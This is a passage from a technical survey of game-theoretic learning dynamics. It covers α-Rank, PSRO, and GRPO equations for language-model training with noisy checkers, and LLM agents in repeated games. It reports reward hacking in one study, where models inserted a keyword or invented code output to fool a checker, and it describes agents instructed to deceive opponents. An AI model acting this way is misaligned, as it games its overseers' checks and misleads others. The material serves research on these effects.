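Their alternative finds the stationary distribution by solving an optimisation problem. It improves its estimate by sampling one profile at a time, so it never stores the matrix. A second version starts with a few strategies per player and gradually adds best responses. On random matrices with 10,000 rows, the method was about 1,000 times faster than the standard code, and it handled a problem with 33 million profiles. In a driving simulation with five cars and five driving styles, both versions found the profile known to be best. However,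 the worst-case running time is no better than before, and there is no proof that the second version converges.

### Policy-space response oracles

A ranking can also guide training. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, build a meta-game while they train the agents in it:

1. Start with one or a few policies per player and fill in the payoff table.
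2. Use a "meta-solver" to assign a probability to each policy in the table.
3. For each player, train a new policy by deep reinforcement learning against opponents drawn with these probabilities.
4. Add the new policies to the table and repeat.

The meta-solver determines which opponents a new policy learns to beat. If it always chose the latest policy, training would be ordinary self-play and could cycle. If it gave all earlier policies equal weight, training would resemble fictitious play.

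Lanctot and colleagues proposed projected replicator dynamics as one meta-solver. It runs the replicator equation on the meta-game but keeps every policy's probability at or above a fixed floor, moving the probabilities to the nearest permitted values whenever one would fall below it. If policy A beats policy B, the plain replicator equation would end with A alone, so the next policy would train only against A and might lose to B. With a floor of 5 per cent, the next policy would still play against B in one game out of twenty.

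Paul Muller and colleagues later used α-Rank as the meta-solver. Ordinary training maximises the average payoff, but α-Rank at large $\alpha$ depends only on who beats whom. Suppose the table holds rock, paper and scissors with equal weights, and training could produce either of two policies. One beats rock by 1 and loses to the others by 0.1, for an average of 0.27. The other beats all three by 0.1. Training would choose the first, which α-Rank would then place last with a score of 0.1. The second would have received the whole score. The training objective therefore has to change along with the meta-solver. Yang and colleagues also note reports that a poor initial set of policies can keep training with α-Rank from finding the top-ranked strategies.

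### Ranking language models and their products

α-Rank orders agents within one game, but developers often want a single ranking across many tasks. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, do this in two stages. They used a language model to write search algorithms and compared each result with 15 established algorithms in more than 400 games. They ran α-Rank within each game and then treated the resulting order as a ballot. A voting method, Soft Condorcet Optimization, fitted one rating per algorithm so as to contradict as few pairwise preferences as possible. The new algorithms ranked above the standard method PUCT in 65 per cent of the games used to develop them, 62 per cent of unfamiliar games designed by people and 70 per cent of computer-generated ones. In 17 games that used neural networks the figure was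 53 per cent, with a standard error of 8 points, so there was no clear difference.

*Self-evolving expertise in complex non-verifiable subject domains* (2025) ranks the dialogue agents in one tournament using Elo, α-Rank, and a statistical model that allows for draws. It uses α-Rank to look for cycles that the other two methods cannot represent. *RoboPhD* (2026), which evolves agents that write database queries, relies on Elo and claims that Elo handles rock-paper-scissors patterns naturally. In its example, results vary between samples of questions. Elo averages over such variation, but if the same cycle appeared on every sample, the ratings would still predict even odds for matches that one side always wins.

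A chatbot's ranking can depend as much on the choice of questions as on the choice of opponents. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) treat evaluation as a three-player game. One player chooses a prompt that separates the models, and the other two choose models to answer it. A model's rating is what a player would gain or lose by switching to it at a particular equilibrium. They select this equilibrium so that adding exact copies of a prompt or model doesn't change the ratings. They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, then added repeated prompts chosen to make the top model do badly. After 250 additions, that model had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but its equilibrium rating still put it first after 500. The top model also judged all the answers, so the experiment is better evidence about the rating methods than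 about the models.

This method addresses the weakness to copies that α-Rank showed in rock-paper-scissors, but it brings back the problem of choosing an equilibrium. It also needs a judgement of every pair of models on every prompt, and Liu and colleagues expect it to be hard to scale beyond tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models.

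## Deep networks and language models

The learners discussed so far mostly stored a separate number for each action in each state. A language model has billions of weights, each of which can affect its answers to many prompts. The derivations assumed that actions can change independently, that steps are small and that the learner follows the gradient itself, but all three assumptions can fail in a large network.

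### Shared weights

Suppose a network computes the logit of action $i$ as $\theta\cdot\phi_i$, where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $\phi_i$ is a list of features of the action. The softmax policy gradient then moves the logits by

$$\dot\ell_i=\sum_j K_{ij}\,x_j A_j,\qquad K_{ij}=\phi_i\cdot\phi_j .$$

The number $K_{ij}$ measures how much an update to the logit of action $j$ changes the logit of action $i$. If $K_{ij}$ is 1 for $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, the formula reduces to the one for separate logits.

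In this example, three equally likely actions have payoffs of 1, 0 and 0.2. The network treats the first two as similar, with $K_{12}=0.9$, and the third as unrelated.

| Action | Payoff | Rate of change, separate logits | Rate of change, shared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.067 | +0.020 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.044 | +0.009 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.022 | −0.029 |

The worst action gains probability because it resembles the best one. Its probability eventually falls towards zero, but for any given policy the gap between the first two logits grows only a tenth as fast. Neural Replicator Dynamics does not prevent this, because it removes the factor $x_j$ but not $K_{ij}$.

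A network also uses the same weights for different prompts, so training on one question can improve or worsen its answers to others, whereas in a table the policy for a question changes only when the learner trains on that question.

### Large steps and rescaled gradients

Training often reuses each batch of answers for several updates. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues describe in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) how this makes the policy change much more between batches. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits the change by clipping. Once an action's probability has moved too far from its value when the batch was collected, typically by about 20 per cent, moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. Mean-field equations include neither the reuse nor the clipping.

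Optimisers such as Adam also divide each weight's update by the typical recent size of its gradient. For a two-action learner with one logit and no noise, the gradient is $x(1-x)g$, and dividing by its size leaves only its sign:

$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

The factor $x(1-x)$ is the same as in the replicator equation, but the size of the payoff gap no longer matters. In the stag hunt, a player who starts at 90 per cent stag now needs a partner who starts above 31 per cent, compared with 35 per cent under the replicator equation. In a real network, the typical gradient size also depends on sampling noise and on all the other prompts that use the same weight, so one game alone is not enough to calculate the rescaling.

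### Group-relative policy optimisation

Language models learn much of their mathematical and programming skill through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0. In a standard algorithm for this, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

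Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived a mean-field equation for GRPO by treating each complete answer as a single action. In the simplest version, answers to a problem are either right or wrong. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong answer and $z$ its log-odds, which training adjusts. A small increase in $z$ changes the log-probability of a wrong answer by $1-p$ and that of a right answer by $-p$ per unit. If $f_r$ and $f_w$ are the average advantages of right and wrong answers, the expected update to $z$ is proportional to

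$$p\,f_w\,(1-p)-(1-p)\,f_r\,p=-p(1-p)\,(f_r-f_w).$$

Converting the log-odds back into a probability multiplies this by $p(1-p)$ a second time:

$$\dot p=-\eta\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^2\,(f_r-f_w),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The replicator equation contains $p(1-p)$ only once. Rad and colleagues call their dynamics "replicator-style", but the squared factor is the mark of the softmax policy gradient.

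Dividing by the standard deviation partly makes up for the slowness. In a large group with a perfect checker, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the speed becomes $[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$. With $\eta=1$, reducing wrong answers from 99 to 50 per cent takes about 20 units of time, compared with 4.6 under the replicator equation and 108 under the softmax gradient without this division. The speed is greatest when the model gets half its answers right, which agrees with other findings that models learn most from problems of medium difficulty.

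Learning on hard problems is slower with small groups than the equation predicts. If one answer in a hundred is right, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no right answer. Every reward in such a group is zero, and so are the advantages. Averaged over all groups, the update to $z$ is about a quarter of the predicted size.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Suppose the checker accepts right answers at a true-positive rate TPR and wrong ones at a false-positive rate FPR. The average rewards of right and wrong answers then differ by $J=\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}$, and the equation becomes

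$$\dot p=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,[\,p(1-p)\,]^2,$$

where $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The model improves if $J$ is positive and gets worse if $J$ is negative. At $J=0$ the two rates are equal, the reward carries no information about correctness, and the equation predicts no change.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, using groups of eight answers and flipping rewards at random. They ran each setting five times, with 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

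| $J$ | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of change matches the prediction, but the speed of the collapse does not. For a problem that the model solves 12.8 per cent of the time, the equation predicts that the decline at $J=-0.1$ will be more than ten times slower than the improvement at $J=1$, but the model lost nearly all its ability in the same number of updates. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may write answers that exceed the length limit. Such answers receive no reward even when their approach is correct, which would lower $J$ further.

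The two rows with $J=0.3$ also differ. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formula for that stage predicts better results with the checker that never rejects right answers, and that checker did worse. The start of training explains the result better. At the model's initial success rate, the equation with groups of eight gives about 25 per cent faster learning with the checker that never accepts wrong answers.

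They ask in their title whether noise changes only the rate of learning or also its final outcome, and conclude that it changes only the rate when $J$ is above 0. The runs were too short to confirm this. The slowdown can also be severe. If the checker misjudges a quarter of right answers and a quarter of wrong ones, $J$ is 0.5. Learning is then half as fast as with a perfect checker when half the answers are wrong, but only about a ninth as fast when 1 per cent are wrong. A model trained for a fixed time can therefore end up noticeably worse.

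*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, with exceptions. When 40 per cent of questions had their rewards flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent were flipped, although $J$ was 0.4.

A more basic problem is that real checkers do not make mistakes at random. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models added it to mostly sound working, and their accuracy levelled off below that of normal training. When it was "python", they learned to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. The two-class equation rules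 out such a collapse, because the checker accepted every right answer and $J$ could therefore never be negative. The equation fails because it treats all wrong answers alike, whereas here a wrong answer with the keyword earned the full reward. It therefore needs a separate class for each kind of answer that the checker treats differently.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an experiment in which even random rewards substantially raised a model's scores on a mathematics benchmark because of a bias in GRPO's clipping. Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect when steps are small, so this result suggests that steps in practice are too large for their equation to apply.

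Many training runs also penalise the model for moving away from its original policy. The penalty adds a term to the equation that pulls the log-odds towards their original value, much like the reference policy in DeepNash's training. The wrong share then settles between 0 and 1, below its original value if $J$ is positive and above it if $J$ is negative.

### Can training add new solutions?

If $p=1$, the equation gives $\dot p=0$. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen solutions the model already has but cannot reliably go beyond them. A softmax gives every answer a nonzero probability, so in practice the limit depends on how many answers the model samples.

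Researchers usually test the claim with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a common finding that trained models do better on the first attempt, but the original models catch up when $k$ is large. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count on two mathematics benchmarks in which only 0 to 1 per cent of problems were solved by the trained model but not the original, with up to 1,024 attempts each. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that training with three algorithms mainly corrected the model's choices at a few positions in each answer, and argues that training selects among existing abilities.

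On the other side, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can learn to solve new problems by becoming more reliable at the steps they require. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It solves the problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,024 attempts would almost certainly fail. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the hard problem 12 per cent of the time without having learned any new steps. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) agrees that problems without any correct sample provide no training signal, but argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend what the model solves.

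Transfer of this kind requires shared weights, which the equation leaves out. The equation's limit applies to a problem practised in isolation, so it does not show what a network can learn from many problems together. *What Outcome RL Buys* also points out that the earlier evidence is observational, because no study had supplied the missing knowledge and tested whether training could then use it.

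### Loss of diversity

The extra factor of probability also favours one right answer over another. Suppose two methods of solving a problem always succeed, and the model uses them with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$. Both have the same advantage $A$, so the replicator equation leaves their ratio unchanged. Under the softmax gradient,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{x_1}{x_2}=(x_1-x_2)\,A,$$

and the more common method pulls ahead. If the model starts with 30 per cent on one method, 10 per cent on the other and 60 per cent on a single wrong answer, the first method begins as 75 per cent of right answers. By the time only 1 per cent of answers are wrong, it makes up 96 per cent. Rad and colleagues prove that one method eventually takes over completely unless the leading methods start exactly equal.

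A model can also lose its only right answers to a problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found, in a study of 3,000 prompts, that models trained with ordinary GRPO stopped solving problems that the original model solved only rarely. The two-class equation cannot produce this loss, because with an accurate checker the share of right answers never falls. Small groups and shared weights can produce it, because a right answer that seldom appears in a group gets little support while updates from other problems keep changing its probability. The paper's remedy is to train only on problems where the original model gives enough right answers and to keep the model close to its original behaviour on the rest.

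Petrenko and colleagues studied diversity through the entropy of the model's choice of each next word or word fragment. Entropy tends to fall when choices that are already likely also have positive advantages. Their general formula includes the interaction between every pair of choices. They simplify it to this rule by assuming that different choices do not affect one another through the weights, so the rule is an approximation in a real network.

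Implementation details also affect how quickly entropy is lost. Reusing batches speeds up the loss, while asymmetric clipping, which might allow a probability to rise by 28 per cent but fall by only 20, slows it. Petrenko and colleagues also found that rounding log-probabilities to 16 bits tends to speed up the loss, because increases in probability are clipped sooner and decreases later. Computing these values at full precision removes this bias.

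Diversity is at even greater risk when the model provides its own reward. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) examines a method that rewards whichever answer is most common in a group. With two possible answers and a large group, an answer becomes more likely whenever its share exceeds one half. This is a coordination game the model plays with itself, so a model that starts out giving the right answer 45 per cent of the time learns the wrong one.

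Training Qwen3-4B-Base this way on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, raised its pass@1 from 10.0 to 16.7 per cent but lowered its pass@16 from 32.4 to 16.7 per cent. The final figures are equal because the model now answered each problem either always correctly or always incorrectly.

Zhou and colleagues' alternative also rewards reasoning that differs from the other answers in the group, and adds an entropy bonus and asymmetric clipping. It reached 20.6 and 40.9 per cent. Pass@16 was 35.6 per cent without the novelty reward and 26.7 per cent without asymmetric clipping, so the clipping contributed more in this test.

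### Putting language models into a replicator equation

Another line of research applies the replicator equation to the payoffs that trained language models earn against one another. The models' weights do not change, so the equation describes hypothetical adoption, in which users switch to agents that earn more. The equation would hold if, for example, users copied one another by proportional imitation.

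*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* gave copies of Gemma-3-12B neutral, deceptive or benevolent instructions. Each pairing played 15 repeated prisoner's dilemmas of 30 rounds, with 10 per cent of actions flipped at random. The table gives average payoffs per round, which fit the results for games where agents could exchange messages.

| Agent | Against neutral | Against deceptive | Against benevolent |
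|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.33 | 1.55 | 1.84 |
| Deceptive | 1.69 | 1.45 | 1.63 |
| Benevolent | 2.34 | 1.68 | 1.90 |

Benevolent agents earn the most against every opponent, so the replicator equation predicts that they take over from any mixture that includes them. But their advantage over neutral agents in a neutral population is only 0.01. They would need about 300 units of time to grow from 1 per cent to half of a neutral population, compared with about 20 in a deceptive one. When the researchers resampled the games to allow for chance, an all-benevolent population was stable in 70 per cent of the resulting payoff tables. Taking over a neutral population would also lower everyone's payoff, from 2.33 to 1.90.

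Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had copies of Kimi-K2 write programs to play for them. Each program could read its opponent's code, and the agents could rewrite their programs between matches. Some agents had instructions to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the replicator equation had two stable outcomes, one with only cooperative agents and one with only deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take their opponent's coins, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. A forecast from one game therefore may not hold in another, even with the same model and instructions.

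Population size can also affect which model selection favours. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which six players contribute to a shared pool and may lose their savings if it falls short of a target. They measured the payoffs of five commercial models and simulated imitation with the Fermi rule and rare mutations. When the population was a single group of six, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to its partners. Within one group, the player who contributes less always has the higher expected payoff, unless a shortfall is certain to destroy everyone's savings. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk, because its groups usually met the target. The favoured model had already changed at a population of seven or eight. The replicator equation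 assumes an infinite population, so it would miss the result for small populations.

The starting mixture also affects such forecasts. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) simulated populations of 12 agents using strategies written by four models. From an even starting mixture without noise, cooperative strategies won most often for 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. When eight agents started out aggressive and 10 per cent of moves were flipped, aggressive strategies won 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent expected by chance.

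Rescaling the payoffs changes only the speed of the replicator equation, but it can change how language models play, and therefore the payoff table measured from their games. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested whether five models behave the same way when only the scale changes. Over 200,000 decisions in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.20's cooperation ranged from 27 to 91 per cent depending on the scale, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 37 to 45 per cent. Multiplying a payoff table measured at one scale therefore does not reliably predict behaviour at another.

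### Models trained against each other

None of these studies trained the models against one another, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner propose combining their games with reinforcement learning through policy-space response oracles. Garrido-Merchán's point about independent learners implies that the single-learner equation applies only while the opponent's policy stays fixed.

For two simple GRPO learners, the two-class derivation still gives a prediction. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and 0, one player's chance of winning is the other's chance of losing, so their rewards have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. The equations are

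$$\dot x=\frac{\eta}{\sigma}[x(1-x)]^2(2y-1),\qquad \dot y=\frac{\eta}{\sigma}[y(1-y)]^2(1-2x).$$

The shared factor $1/\sigma$ from GRPO's normalisation changes only the speed, so the policies follow the same closed loops as under the softmax gradient and do not converge.

In the stag hunt, the normalisation can change the outcome because it speeds up learning for whichever player has the steadier rewards. If the first player hunts stag 90 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, it raises the second player's learning speed relative to the first's by a factor of 2.3. This helps the pair reach stag, since the second player is the one moving towards it.

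These calculations treat each model as a learner with one logit for a single choice. An experimenter could check them by training two models on one fixed prompt for such a game and recording the action probabilities after each update. Training on many games at once would add the effects of shared weights.

### Adapting within a conversation

Language models can also adjust to a partner during a conversation without any change to their weights. The model then follows a fixed policy that depends on the transcript, which works like the memory states described earlier. Such a policy could still imitate a learning rule, for instance by repeating actions more often after higher rewards, as Cross learning does.

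So far, there is little evidence that language models' behaviour matches any of the derived rules. In the games between Gemma agents, the neutral agents behaved much like strict versions of tit-for-tat. When they could exchange messages, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9 to 22 per cent. Messages have no such effect in Cross learning, which responds only to the agent's own actions and rewards. In Han and colleagues' study, play in most games did not exactly match any of four standard strategies, and the models' next moves generally depended more on their own last action than on their partner's.

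Huynh and colleagues placed models among five scripted partners and compared their play with the best response. Only 186 of 1,000 games were exactly optimal, and in all of these the best response was the equal share that the models tended to contribute anyway. When partners gave nothing, the target was unreachable, yet Qwen3-235B contributed more than it did with generous partners. Three models could usually identify which strategy earned more at a given risk, but this barely affected what they contributed.

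Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents adapted more clearly. A language model acting as judge classed only 9.9 per cent of their strategies after the first match as unrelated to the opponent's previous program. The rest countered, exploited, copied or tried to mislead the opponent. Copying resembles imitation in a population, but an agent that designs a countermeasure can introduce a strategy that no agent has used before, which the replicator equation does not allow.

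A more direct test would be to show a model several transcripts with identical actions but different rewards and measure the log-odds of its next action. Under Cross learning with small steps, extra reward for an action should raise that action's log-odds in proportion to the extra reward, and by more if the action was rare.
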